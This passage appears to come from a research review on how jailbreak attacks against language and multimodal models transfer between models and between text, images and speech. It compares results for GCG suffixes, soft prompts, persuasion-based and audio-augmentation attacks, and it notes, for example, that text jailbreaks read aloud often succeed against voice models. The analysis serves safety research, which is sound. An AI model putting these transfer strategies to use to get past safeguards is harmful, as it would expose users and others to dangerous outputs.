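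The positive results have much less independent support. No other group seems to have published a repeat of UltraBreak's transfer tests, although its code is public. Zhang and colleagues did test FORCE on new models and found strong transfer, but they reported this in the paper whose other figures are hard to trust.

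## Why does transfer between models depend on the modality?

Text suffixes made on one model sometimes work on others, while optimised images usually fail even on close relatives of the source model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute the difference to where an attack acts. A data-space attack changes the raw input, while a representation-space attack changes the vectors a model uses to encode that input. They hypothesise that data-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks can do so only if the two models arrange their representations in nearly the same way.

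On this account, a text suffix attacks the data, while an optimised image in effect attacks the representation. The claim about images is controversial because pixels are raw data too. Two of the researchers, including Rylan Schaeffer, had also worked on the study in which images failed to transfer between more than 40 models.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Suppose one network stores each input as two numbers and outputs the first. A second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any input that produces a bad output from one also does so from the other. But if an attacker directly adds 1 to the first stored number in each network, the first network's output rises by 1 while the second's doesn't change.

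Gupta and colleagues generalise this to networks of the form

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the representation of input x, a list of H numbers, and w is a list of H weights that turns the representation into a single output. The second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. In the example above, Q swaps the two numbers. The matrices cancel, so both networks compute the same function:

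(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

A data-space attack replaces x with x + δ. The matrices cancel as before, so both outputs change by the same amount for any δ.

A representation-space attack adds δ after the network has encoded the input. The first output changes by w · δ, and the second by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · Qδ. The attack has the same effect on both networks only if

wᵀQδ = wᵀδ

This holds for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which is the paper's condition. For one particular attack, the two networks only need to give the same weight to the direction of δ, but an arbitrary Q usually won't satisfy even that.

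### What a random rotation does to the attack

To find out how badly the attack fails, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If the size of δ is limited, the attacker does best by pointing it along w. The transfer ratio R, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, R is negative half the time, and the attack then pushes the second network the wrong way.

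Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so R is usually close to zero. Its average size is about √(2/(πH)), and the chance that its size reaches t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). The table lists both for three values of H. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically have an H of 4,096.

| H | Average size of R | Chance that its size reaches 0.1 |
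|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5.0% | at most 56% |
| 1,024 | 2.5% | at most 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 1.2% | under 3 in a billion |

The average effect falls as 1/√H, so it halves each time H quadruples. The paper describes the size of the harm as falling exponentially with dimension, but only the chance of an unusually large effect falls that fast.

The same arithmetic suggests why attacking eight models at once might not help the attack transfer to a ninth. With 4,096 dimensions, eight random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a single perturbation can push along all of them. Its effect on each model is about 35% (1/√8) of the effect of an equally large perturbation made for that model alone. On a ninth model, the average effect is still about 1.2%. If images behave like representation-space attacks, this could explain why each image that Schaeffer and colleagues tested broke all eight models in its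 group and none outside it.

### Tests inside real networks

Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random seed, and all reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign photographs from one class to a different, chosen class. They added it either to the pixels or to the network's representation at one of four layers.

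The pixel perturbations worked as well or nearly as well on other copies as on the ones they were made on. The representation perturbations worked on the copies they were made on but mostly failed on the others. A few made at the first layer transferred to some extent, perhaps because the copies haven't diverged much by that layer. Making the representation perturbations larger didn't help them transfer, and neither did optimising them on up to seven copies at once.

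The result for representations is convincing because the attacks didn't transfer even between networks with the same design and training data. The result for pixels is less informative. The researchers capped the change to each value at between 0.25 and 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they commonly do, those limits let an attacker change much of the picture. The attacker could draw in a frog, for example, and any good classifier would then label the image as a frog.

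For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker inserts where the vectors for ordinary words would go. Unlike tokens, which must come from the model's vocabulary, soft prompts can take any value. The researchers optimised 80 such vectors on each of eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then tested the vectors on the other models that used vectors of the same length, and had GPT-4.1-mini score how harmful and helpful the answers were. Many of the soft prompts worked on their source model, though results varied widely between repeat runs. They almost never worked on another model.

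That failure was almost inevitable. Each model family learns its own vectors for words, so even the vectors for an ordinary English sentence would probably be noise if copied from Llama into Qwen. The test confirms that unrelated models' representations don't match, but few people would have expected them to.

A second experiment is more informative because it used models whose representations are aligned with each other. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on three datasets, saving a copy every 200 steps up to 800, which gave them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts made on one model consistently worked on others, often equally well.

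Gupta and colleagues measured how closely the models' representations matched by running 100 passages of web text through each model. Cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, was above 0.9 for every pair of the 13 models. For unrelated models it was below 0.05, roughly what random rotations would produce.

They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in one model with the pattern in another. Rotating a model's representations changes the direction of every vector but leaves this pattern unchanged. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models and between about 0.4 and 0.99 for unrelated ones. Some unrelated models therefore seem to arrange the same texts in nearly the same shape, but rotated, as in the derivation.

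The highest of those CKA scores may be inflated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA scores can be high even for unrelated representations when the vectors are long and there are few samples. Here the vectors had thousands of entries and there were only 100 samples. The formula Gupta and colleagues give also leaves out centring, so a large component common to all of a model's vectors could raise the score. The cosine results don't depend on CKA and fit the pattern of transfer better.

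### Are pixels data or representation?

The most direct comparison between text and images comes from the Prismatic suite, the open vision-language models on which the image attacks had mostly failed. Gupta and colleagues took 16 of these models and used GCG to optimise text suffixes on two at a time, with 25 harmful requests. They then tested each suffix on the other 14 with new requests.

Transfer rates ranged from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same suffix. Transfer tended to be stronger when the source and target shared a language model. Some successful suffixes produced harmful answers that were quite unlike the stock openings they were optimised for. The researchers take this as a sign that the suffixes override the model's instructions in general.

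So text suffixes can transfer between models in this suite, although many transfers failed. But the researchers gave the models no images during the test. In effect, they were attacking 16 language models that had received extra training, several of them starting from the same original model. We can learn little from the results about how these models combine text with images, and unsurprisingly, sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

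Gupta and colleagues argue that the images failed because text is the real data for a vision-language model built from an existing language model. They say an image acts like a disturbance to the model's internal activity, and they compare it to a brain implant.

The derivation doesn't support this by itself. In a representation-space attack, the attacker adds the same vector to both networks. When someone sends the same picture to two models, each model encodes it with its own encoder and projector, so the two networks don't receive the same vector. By the derivation's definitions, sending the same picture is a data-space attack and should transfer perfectly.

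An attack should transfer only if the two models compute the same function, though. The derivation assumes that they agree on every input, including attacked ones. Two real models may both describe a photograph of a dog correctly and still respond quite differently to optimised static. The argument about images therefore needs a further premise, that vision-language models agree on ordinary pictures but diverge on strange ones. This divergence could plausibly arise in the projector, since each developer trains its own.

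Gupta and colleagues compared how several vision-language models represented 100 CIFAR-10 photographs at different stages. After the projector, no two models had closely matching vectors, although CKA was high in some groups. By the last layer, models built on the same language model represented the photographs very similarly again. This suggests that each projector maps images to its own part of the representation space, and that the language model learns to interpret them during training.

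The researchers then bypassed the encoder and projector by taking the vectors that a projector had produced for an image and optimising noise on them directly against the language model. These attacks did transfer. The paper's abstract attributes this to alignment in the space after the projector, which seems to conflict with the finding that the models' image representations weren't aligned there.

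According to the derivation, whether a representation-space attack transfers depends on the weights w applied to the representation, not on where φ maps each input. Two models built from the same language model can process an inserted vector in the same way even if their projectors map the same photograph to different representations. On this reading, a pixel attack fails to transfer because the projectors differ, and an attack made just after the projector avoids this problem. The failed transfer between the one-stage and two-stage models also fits this explanation, since they in effect started from different projectors.

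This doesn't explain everything, because Rando and colleagues found that images also failed to transfer from Chameleon, an early-fusion model that has no such projector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models must also represent images differently enough to prevent transfer, but they didn't test any early-fusion models. That gap matters because they say most of the largest commercial models use this design.

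They also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Each has many nonlinear layers, and two models often have representations of different lengths. When the lengths differ, no invertible matrix relates the representations, and an attacker can't add the same vector to both. The researchers could only compare models with vectors of the same length. They don't claim that representation-space attacks transfer only when the models' geometry closely matches.

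Other researchers had already reported images that transfer, and Gupta and colleagues list three ways these differ from their own attacks. Some contain meaningful content, such as readable text. Some only provoke toxic language in general, without making the model follow a harmful instruction. Others target a single request. The image from UltraBreak, published the following year, doesn't fit the last two descriptions, because it worked on many requests and got real answers from several families of model. It may fit the first, because the optimiser produced letter-like shapes in it.

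More of these results fit the rule that a perturbation transfers when it is made of things that different models have learned to process in similar ways. Even a gibberish suffix consists of word fragments that appear many times in language models' training data. Models probably process readable words in a picture in similar ways too. Optimised static doesn't meet this condition, because nothing in training leads two models to process it alike. Under this rule, transfer depends less on whether the input is text or an image than on whether the attack uses parts that are common in training data.

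### Too much freedom in the image

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture instead that an image gives the optimiser too many degrees of freedom. A GCG suffix has 20 tokens, each from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, so the attacker controls at most about 350 bits. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, and each value could take 256 levels, so the attacker controls about 6.3 million bits.

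*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) measures how much of a model's output an attacker can control by changing its internal activations. Over a wide range of model sizes, the attacker needed between 16 and 25 bits of control over the activations for each bit of output. Changing the activations for a single token was enough to dictate up to about 100 tokens of the answer. The paper takes this as support for the idea that adversarial attacks work because the input has so many more dimensions than the output.

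At the upper rate, forcing one 20-token opening takes about 9,000 bits of control on one model and about 70,000 on eight, which is roughly 1% of what the image nominally provides. The comparison is rough, because an encoder discards much of the detail in an image and a universal image has to work for many requests. But it suggests that an image has ample capacity to force the opening on eight models separately.

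The optimiser's freedom to adjust many values can't be the whole explanation either. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on eight near-copies of a target model, the images transferred to the target almost completely, even though they had just as many pixels. The faint patterns that fool image classifiers also have many adjustable values and still transfer between classifiers of different designs, although strict limits on the patterns' size give the optimiser less freedom.

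The experiments by Gupta and colleagues don't always separate the two explanations. A soft prompt of 80 vectors with 4,096 entries each has 327,680 adjustable numbers, whereas a GCG suffix is a choice of 20 tokens. Soft prompts differ from suffixes both in the space they act on and in how much freedom they give the optimiser, and either difference could explain why they fail to transfer. The results on the 13 fine-tuned models are better evidence for geometry, because soft prompts gave the optimiser just as much freedom there and did transfer.

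UltraBreak, by contrast, kept the attack in pixel space but restricted the patterns that the optimiser could use, and transfer rose sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that reliable transfer might need such constraints, because adding more models to the group was unlikely to constrain the image enough.

The two explanations are compatible. An optimiser with enormous freedom is likely to find a pattern that depends on details of the source model, and those details are of little use on a model with different geometry. But the explanations suggest different ways to improve an attack. If freedom is the main obstacle, an attacker can restrict the optimiser without knowing anything about the target, whereas if geometry is the main obstacle, the attacker needs models that closely resemble the target.

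### Will transfer increase as models converge?

If similar representations help attacks to transfer, transfer should become easier as models become more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. The more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one event. In that world, models that learn which observations tend to occur together learn the same similarities between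 events, whichever modality they are trained on.

The researchers acknowledge that real observations lose information. It is hard to see how a picture could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". In one of their tests, language and vision models agreed more closely when captions were more detailed, as you'd expect if missing information limits convergence.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they use a vision model to find the most similar other images and a language model to find the most similar other captions, then count how many pairs appear in both lists. More capable language models shared more of these neighbours with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment.

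Gupta and colleagues suggest that convergence could eventually allow "one-size-fits-all" representation-space attacks. Their own derivation points the other way. Huh and colleagues define a model's representation by its kernel, which is the table of inner products between the vectors for all pairs of inputs:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

A rotation changes every vector but none of these inner products. Two networks related by a random rotation would therefore get a perfect alignment score, but a representation-space attack transferred from one to the other would keep only about 1.2% of its effect on average. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) summarises earlier work suggesting that real networks are somewhat like this, with different coordinates but consistent distances.

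However, convergence would make such attacks easier to translate. An attacker who knew Q could add Q⁻¹δ to the second network instead of δ. The matrices would cancel again, and the attack would have exactly the original effect. Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned layer, so a usable map between two models can exist. But the attacker needs access to the internals of both models to apply the translated attack, and with that access could optimise an attack on the second model directly.

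Convergence is more likely to matter for data-space attacks, since models with similar representations probably respond to inputs in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested this with text jailbreaks on 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. For each of 380 pairings, it measured how similar the models' representations were, using the overlap of nearest neighbours, and how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair scored low on the second measure, though some dissimilar pairs scored high.

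This result is a correlation, and the 20 models come from only three families. Models in the same family tend to share training data and safety training as well as representations, and any of these could explain the transfer. The result also makes the division between data-space and representation-space attacks less clear, because similarity between models seems to matter for text too.

Researchers also disagree about whether the convergence is real. Gröger and colleagues point out that larger models can look more alike by chance, for two reasons. Wider models have longer vectors, which inflates measures like CKA. Deeper models have more layers, which gives more pairs to choose from when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairings between images and captions, recalculating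 the scores, and using the results as a baseline. After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but models still shared more nearest neighbours than chance would explain. They conclude that models are converging only on which inputs are close to each other.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend. The baseline for the best match between layers can rise with model size, so subtracting it can hide a real increase. On the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, from the middle or end of the language models, CKA still changed with size in the same direction as before. They regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question. They also note that the original hypothesis concerns agreement on all distances, but its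 main evidence is only about shared neighbours.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for caution about CKA. Untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on average, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity that CKA measures between language models may therefore come from their common architecture. Training made these models less alike on this measure, even though they all learned from human language.

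Attack results so far don't show transfer increasing with scale. Text suffixes made on a small Qwen model rarely worked on GPT-5, and UltraBreak's images generally did worse on larger targets. But both tests used small source models, so they are weak evidence about transfer between two large ones. UltraBreak did transfer better from a larger source, as convergence would predict.

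## Can an attack be carried from one modality into another?

An attacker can turn a text jailbreak into speech with a speech synthesiser, or into an image by drawing the words. The converted attack will work only if the conversion preserves whatever made the text effective and the model responds to speech or images much as it responds to text.

### Meaning and signal

Some jailbreaks work through meaning, such as a fictional frame or a persuasive argument, which is still there when the words are read aloud. Others work through the signal, which is the particular characters, pixels or sound waves that convey the words. Augmentations and optimised static both depend on the signal, so they are among the hardest attacks to carry into another modality.

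Some attacks depend on both signal and meaning. In computer code, for example, punctuation and line breaks are part of the signal but carry much of the meaning, and a speech synthesiser may skip them. An attack's label can also be misleading about which of the two it uses. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight attacks on 12 audio models and classed the strongest, AdvWave, which had an ASR of 96.2%, as originating in audio. But in the version tested, GPT-4o reworded each request over 30 rounds, so the attack changed what the voice said rather than how it sounded.

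*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ten open audio models, using 100 harmful requests. The models answered 7.1% of the plain spoken requests. Putting the request inside a story raised this to 37.6%. Best-of-N with changes to the signal, such as pitch, noise and reverberation, reached only 22.3%, even though it could try several recordings of each request. When Best-of-N varied the speaker's accent, emotion, age and language instead, it reached 45.8%. Changing the language replaces every word, so this last result isn't purely about sound.

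A filter on the spoken input cut the ASR of jailbreaks that stated the harmful instruction openly from 17.6% to 0.4%. It cut the ASR of the two Best-of-N attacks, which get many chances to evade it, by only 2 to 3 points.

### The "alignment curse"

Attacks that work through meaning should transfer most easily between speech and text in a model that processes the two in nearly the same way. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) express this idea as a mathematical bound. "Alignment" here means the similarity between a model's representations of text and audio, not safety training.

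When each jailbreak prompt in a set has a written and a spoken version, the representations at some middle or late layer follow one distribution for the written prompts, P_text, and another for the spoken ones, P_audio. The model gives an unsafe answer with probability f(z) when the representation is z. This function is the same for text and audio because the same network processes both from that layer on. The unsafe-answer rate in each modality is the average of f over that modality's distribution.

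Because f always lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. If KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) is at most δ, then

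|P_audio(unsafe) − P_text(unsafe)| ≤ √(δ/2)

The table applies this to a text attack that succeeds 80% of the time.

| δ | Largest possible gap | Guaranteed success in audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 80% |
| 0.02 | 10 points | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 30% |
| 1.28 | 80 points | 0% |
| 2 | 100 points | 0% |

The bound is uninformative at δ = 2, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 100 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call this value the "curse line" and treat anything below it as informative. But an attack that succeeds at rate τ in text is guaranteed some success in audio only if δ is below 2τ², which is 1.28 for this attack.

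If a voice product gives the language model only a perfect transcript, δ is zero and every text jailbreak works as well spoken as typed.

Close alignment is sufficient but not necessary for an attack to carry across. Two distributions can be far apart and still lead to the same rate of unsafe answers, for instance because the model is bad at refusing unsafe requests in both modalities. A large δ therefore doesn't predict that an attack will fail in audio.

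Even a small δ doesn't guarantee that individual jailbreaks carry over, because the bound compares average success rates. Suppose that, out of ten requests, the written prompts succeed on requests 1 to 5 and the spoken versions succeed on requests 6 to 10. The success rate is 50% in both modalities, although no jailbreak carried over.

Something similar happens with ordinary questions. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested an omni-model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on 1,000 reasoning questions in both writing and speech. It answered 233 correctly only in writing and 107 correctly only in speech. Accuracy was therefore about 13 points higher in writing, but the modality changed whether the answer was correct on 34% of the questions. The model's representations of speech and text were similar in the middle layers by CKA, the measure that ignores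 rotations, but the two versions of a question diverged in the late layers as the model settled on an answer. Similar-looking representations are therefore weak evidence that a spoken prompt will have the same effect as a written one. This is consistent with the bound, since high CKA doesn't imply a low KL divergence.

### Text jailbreaks read aloud

Chen and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on five models that accept both text and speech. They turned the requests into text jailbreaks using three methods, then converted each prompt to speech with a synthesiser. PAP rewrites a request as a persuasive argument, AutoDAN-Turbo draws on a growing library of strategies, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as completing code.

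The table gives average StrongREJECT harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In each cell, the first number is for text and the second is for speech.

| Model | Plain request | PAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.84 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.36 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.74 |
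| InteractiveOmni | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.83 → 0.35 | 0.94 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.21 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.80 → 0.69 |

Most of the attacks still worked when converted to speech. PAP lost almost none of its effectiveness on four of the five models. ReNeLLM lost much more on the two older Qwen models, probably because its prompts rely on symbols and layout that the synthesiser drops or describes. It did better on Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-audio, which the researchers attribute to those models' better understanding of audio.

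The drop from text to speech may overstate the effect of the modality. Each method tries many wordings and keeps the ones that work in text, without selecting for those that work in speech. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, so a written prompt that succeeded by luck is likely to succeed again when they score it.

Averaged over the models, spoken PAP scored 0.70 and spoken AutoDAN-Turbo 0.61. Two attacks designed for audio, which also use text, both scored 0.62. Another audio attack, which tried ten edited recordings of each request with changes such as added noise and different speeds, scored 0.23. Reading a good text jailbreak aloud was therefore about as effective as the best attacks designed for audio, and far more effective than editing the sound. However, PAP was allowed more attempts per request, up to 25 written prompts compared with ten edited recordings.

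The same prompts also transferred to other models. Chen and colleagues took the prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and tried them on the other four models. PAP prompts averaged 0.83 in text and 0.71 in speech, and AutoDAN-Turbo prompts averaged 0.62 in text and 0.58 in speech. On GPT-4o-audio, PAP prompts scored 0.81 in speech. An attacker who can only speak to a voice assistant could therefore prepare prompts in text on an open model.

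That comparison favours the transferred prompts, because they leave out every request that had failed on Qwen3-Omni, while the edited recordings cover all 100 requests, including the hard ones. Two of the four target models also belong to the same family as the source model. Even so, these jailbreaks stayed mostly effective after moving to both a new model and a new modality, which no optimised image or sound has done.

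### Do the measured divergences support the explanation?

Chen and colleagues estimated δ for the three attacks on two models. The table compares the drop each estimate allows with the drop they measured. The bound is for probabilities and these drops are in average scores, but nearly the same reasoning applies to any score between 0 and 1.

| Model | Attack | Estimated δ | Largest drop allowed | Measured drop |
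|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | no limit | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | no limit | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | no limit | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | no limit | 0.47 |

The measured drops fit the theory. Where the bound sets a limit, the drop stays within it, and the largest drops are on the model with the largest estimates. But on the Qwen model, ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo had almost the same drop, even though ReNeLLM's δ is 15 times as large. Six data points from two models can't show much more than that attacks tend to transfer better when the representations are closer.

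The estimates of δ are unreliable. The researchers compressed the representations to 15 dimensions because the method is unstable in high dimensions. They then trained a simple classifier to tell speech from text and converted its confidence into an estimate of δ. But discarding dimensions can only reduce the true divergence, and the model may use the discarded dimensions when it answers.

If δ were 0.02 in the full representation, the total variation distance would be at most 0.1, and even the best possible classifier could tell spoken prompts from written ones only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That seems unlikely for a model that can usually tell whether someone is speaking to it. If the two kinds of prompt can be reliably told apart from its full representation, the true δ is large and the bound guarantees nothing, even though the attacks transfer.

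The high estimates have a different problem. Four of the six fall between 3.13 and 3.40. The researchers capped the classifier's confidence to keep the calculation stable, so these four may be close to the highest value the method can produce.

The theorem's bound also requires the representation to contain everything the model uses to write its answer. A single vector doesn't meet this requirement, because a language model looks back at the whole prompt as it writes each word. The vector at the end of the prompt, which the researchers plotted to compare the modalities, therefore isn't enough to determine a whole answer.

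The experiments show that many text jailbreaks also work when spoken. The bound gives a reason to expect this, but the experiments don't establish that it is the explanation. A simpler account is that the model understands the spoken words and responds to the same argument. This requires only that the spoken and written versions match in whatever affects the model's decision to refuse.

### Wording that works better in speech

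If text and speech were interchangeable, the same wording would have about the same ASR in both. Hughes and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their Best-of-N paper, using 164 prefixes, passages placed in front of a request. They found the prefixes on Gemini 1.5 Flash, in both text and audio, using a variant of PAIR that looks for wording that works on many requests.

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash, text | Gemini 1.5 Flash, audio | Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | Gemini 1.5 Pro, audio |
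|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR of the prefixes | 5.4% | 33.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| Best single prefix | 37.7% | 76.7% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| Random prefixes until one succeeds | 57.9% | 98.1% | 42.1% | 74.2% |

On Flash, 161 of the 164 prefixes worked on more requests in audio than in text. Of these, 44 worked on more than 10% of spoken requests and none of the written ones. The advantage held whichever modality the researchers had used to find the prefix, so how they selected prefixes can't explain it. Errors by the automated grader can't explain it either, if they were about as common as in the main Best-of-N results, where human reviewers rejected 14% of the successes it flagged for Flash in audio and 3% in text. That difference is far too small to produce a sixfold gap.

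The best prefix comes close to being the universal jailbreak that the search for augmentations failed to find. It worked on about 122 of 159 spoken requests to Flash (77%), although some of those requests may have been used to find it. The best fixed combination of audio augmentations worked on 5%. On Pro, the prefix worked on 34% of requests and the combination on 8%.

The 44 prefixes that failed in text also complicate the distinction between meaning and signal. Their words were the same in both modalities, so meaning alone can't explain why they worked only in speech. But the wording evidently helped, since spoken requests without a prefix mostly failed. Hughes and colleagues compared these prefixes with the rest on features such as length, role-play and appeals to urgency, and found no clear pattern.

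The result is compatible with the alignment curse, which limits the gap between modalities but doesn't determine which one will be weaker. Rearranging the bound gives the minimum divergence needed for a given gap in behaviour, δ ≥ 2 × gap². The average gap of 28 points on Flash requires a δ of at least 0.16, which is well below the "curse line". An attack can therefore be six times as successful in speech as in text even on a model whose representations of the two are fairly close.

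### Text safety and altered images or sound

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) makes the most dramatic claims about crossing modalities. It reports that models which refused nearly every written request answered more than 75% of them after a simple change to an image or a recording. The researchers tested four vision-language models and three audio models, including a version of GPT-4o in each group.

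The study's 1,900 prompts come from only 190 requests, each made into one written prompt, three images and six recordings. Of these requests, 100 concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, 60 concern other harms such as hate speech and illegal weapons, and 30 concern child sexual exploitation.

The highest ASRs are almost all on CBRN requests. On Meta's two Llama 4 models, FigStep-Pro, which splits sensitive words across parts of an image, had an ASR of up to 89% on CBRN requests but no more than 40.8% on general ones. On GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o, no image attack exceeded 24%, even on CBRN requests. In audio, adding an echo had an ASR of 75% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% on GPT-4o-audio for CBRN requests, while most audio changes stayed below 10% for general requests.

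The Llama 4 result is the best evidence that text safety can fail to carry over to images, because it compares the same models on the same requests. But FigStep-Pro also rearranges the request and adds a harmless-looking instruction in text. Without a version that makes the same changes entirely in text, we can't tell how much of the rise comes from using an image.

For GPT-4o, the paper contrasts an attack success rate of 0% in text with 74% in audio "for identical content". The text figure comes from an August 2024 version and the audio figure from a separate audio model released that October, so the two differ in model as well as modality. A fairer comparison uses the same audio model for both conditions, where adding an echo to plain speech raised the success rate from 25% to 74%.

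If that rise is real, a single fixed augmentation works on most CBRN requests to GPT-4o-audio, which would contradict the other searches. Cheng and colleagues found that no edit added more than 1.7 points on a version of the same model. The ten edited recordings in Chen and colleagues' tests scored only 0.08 on a later version, though none had an echo. The difference most likely comes from the type of request. Technical questions vary in how dangerous they are, and models already answered up to a quarter of these when the audio was unchanged.

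The way Kumar and colleagues chose and graded their examples probably raised the rates too. They took examples from existing datasets and dropped the types that had little effect on the models they were testing. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each answer was inappropriate, a looser standard than whether it would help an attacker, and they don't report having people check its verdicts. The child sexual exploitation category has only 30 requests for each kind of recording, so the 63.3% success rate reported for recordings with altered speed on Gemini 2.5 Pro is based on 19 successes and has a margin of error of about 17 points.

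Some of the paper's general conclusions don't match its tests. It states that echo and FigStep-Pro exceeded 70% on CBRN requests "across all models", but its results for GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o contradict this. It describes Gemini as resistant to image attacks and Llama 4 as robust to audio ones, but lists neither combination among its tests. All the researchers work at Enkrypt AI, an AI-security company. The study is a good reason to test CBRN requests separately in each modality, but it isn't strong evidence that simple changes reliably defeat safety training.

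### Refusals carry across too, but unevenly

The bound behind the alignment curse is just as useful to a defender. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of a set of written prompts and δ is 0.02, it gives them to at most 12% of the spoken versions. Chen and colleagues prove this separately, and their results for plain requests are consistent with it, averaging 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. Hughes and colleagues also saw refusals carry over to audio when they played Gemini 1.5 models the sound of gunfire or an explosion and asked for help using the item that made it. The models didn't comply, but they were also poor at identifying sounds.

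Peng and colleagues found less reassuring results in a wider set of models, with an average ASR of 17.0% for harmful requests in text and 21.5% for the same requests in speech. Some models showed much larger differences, in both directions. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 were less safe in speech, apparently because they had too little safety training on audio. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM looked safer in speech, but the researchers attribute this to the models' poor understanding of speech, since a model that can't follow a spoken request can't answer it.

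Models can become much less likely to refuse a harmful request when it includes an image. *MMAligner* (2026) compares written requests with equivalent ones that combine text and an image, and reports that the refusal rate of four open models fell by 31.61% on average when an image was included. LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of the requests with images. The paper also tests whether the models recognized the harmful intent, and concludes that they mostly did but failed to refuse.

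How a model takes in sound seems to affect whether its refusals survive further training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) shows that training on harmless data can weaken refusals. Audio Flamingo 3 passes sound through a compressing projector into a region far from where text enters, and its refusals weakened after training on audio but not on text. Qwen2.5-Omni has no such projector, and both kinds of training weakened its refusals, text more than audio. The paper attributes this to speech and text overlapping where they enter Qwen's language model. That explanation fits poorly with measurements by Chen and colleagues and by Hsu and colleagues, who found speech and text far apart in the model's early layers and closer only in later ones.

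Separate filters can also apply what they learn in one modality to another. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier that recognised harmful content in modalities left out of its training. Leaving out text made the classifier worse at judging speech, which suggests that it had learned something about harmful meaning that applied to both. This fits the result on Chameleon, where a defence trained only on text also blocked optimised images.

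But carrying refusals from text into speech requires more similarity between the modalities than carrying a jailbreak does. An attacker needs only one recording that the model treats like the written version, while a developer needs the model to treat every harmful recording that way, including those an attacker has altered to change the model's response. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for refusals doesn't cover these altered recordings.

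## Do all modalities share a weakness that one attack could exploit?

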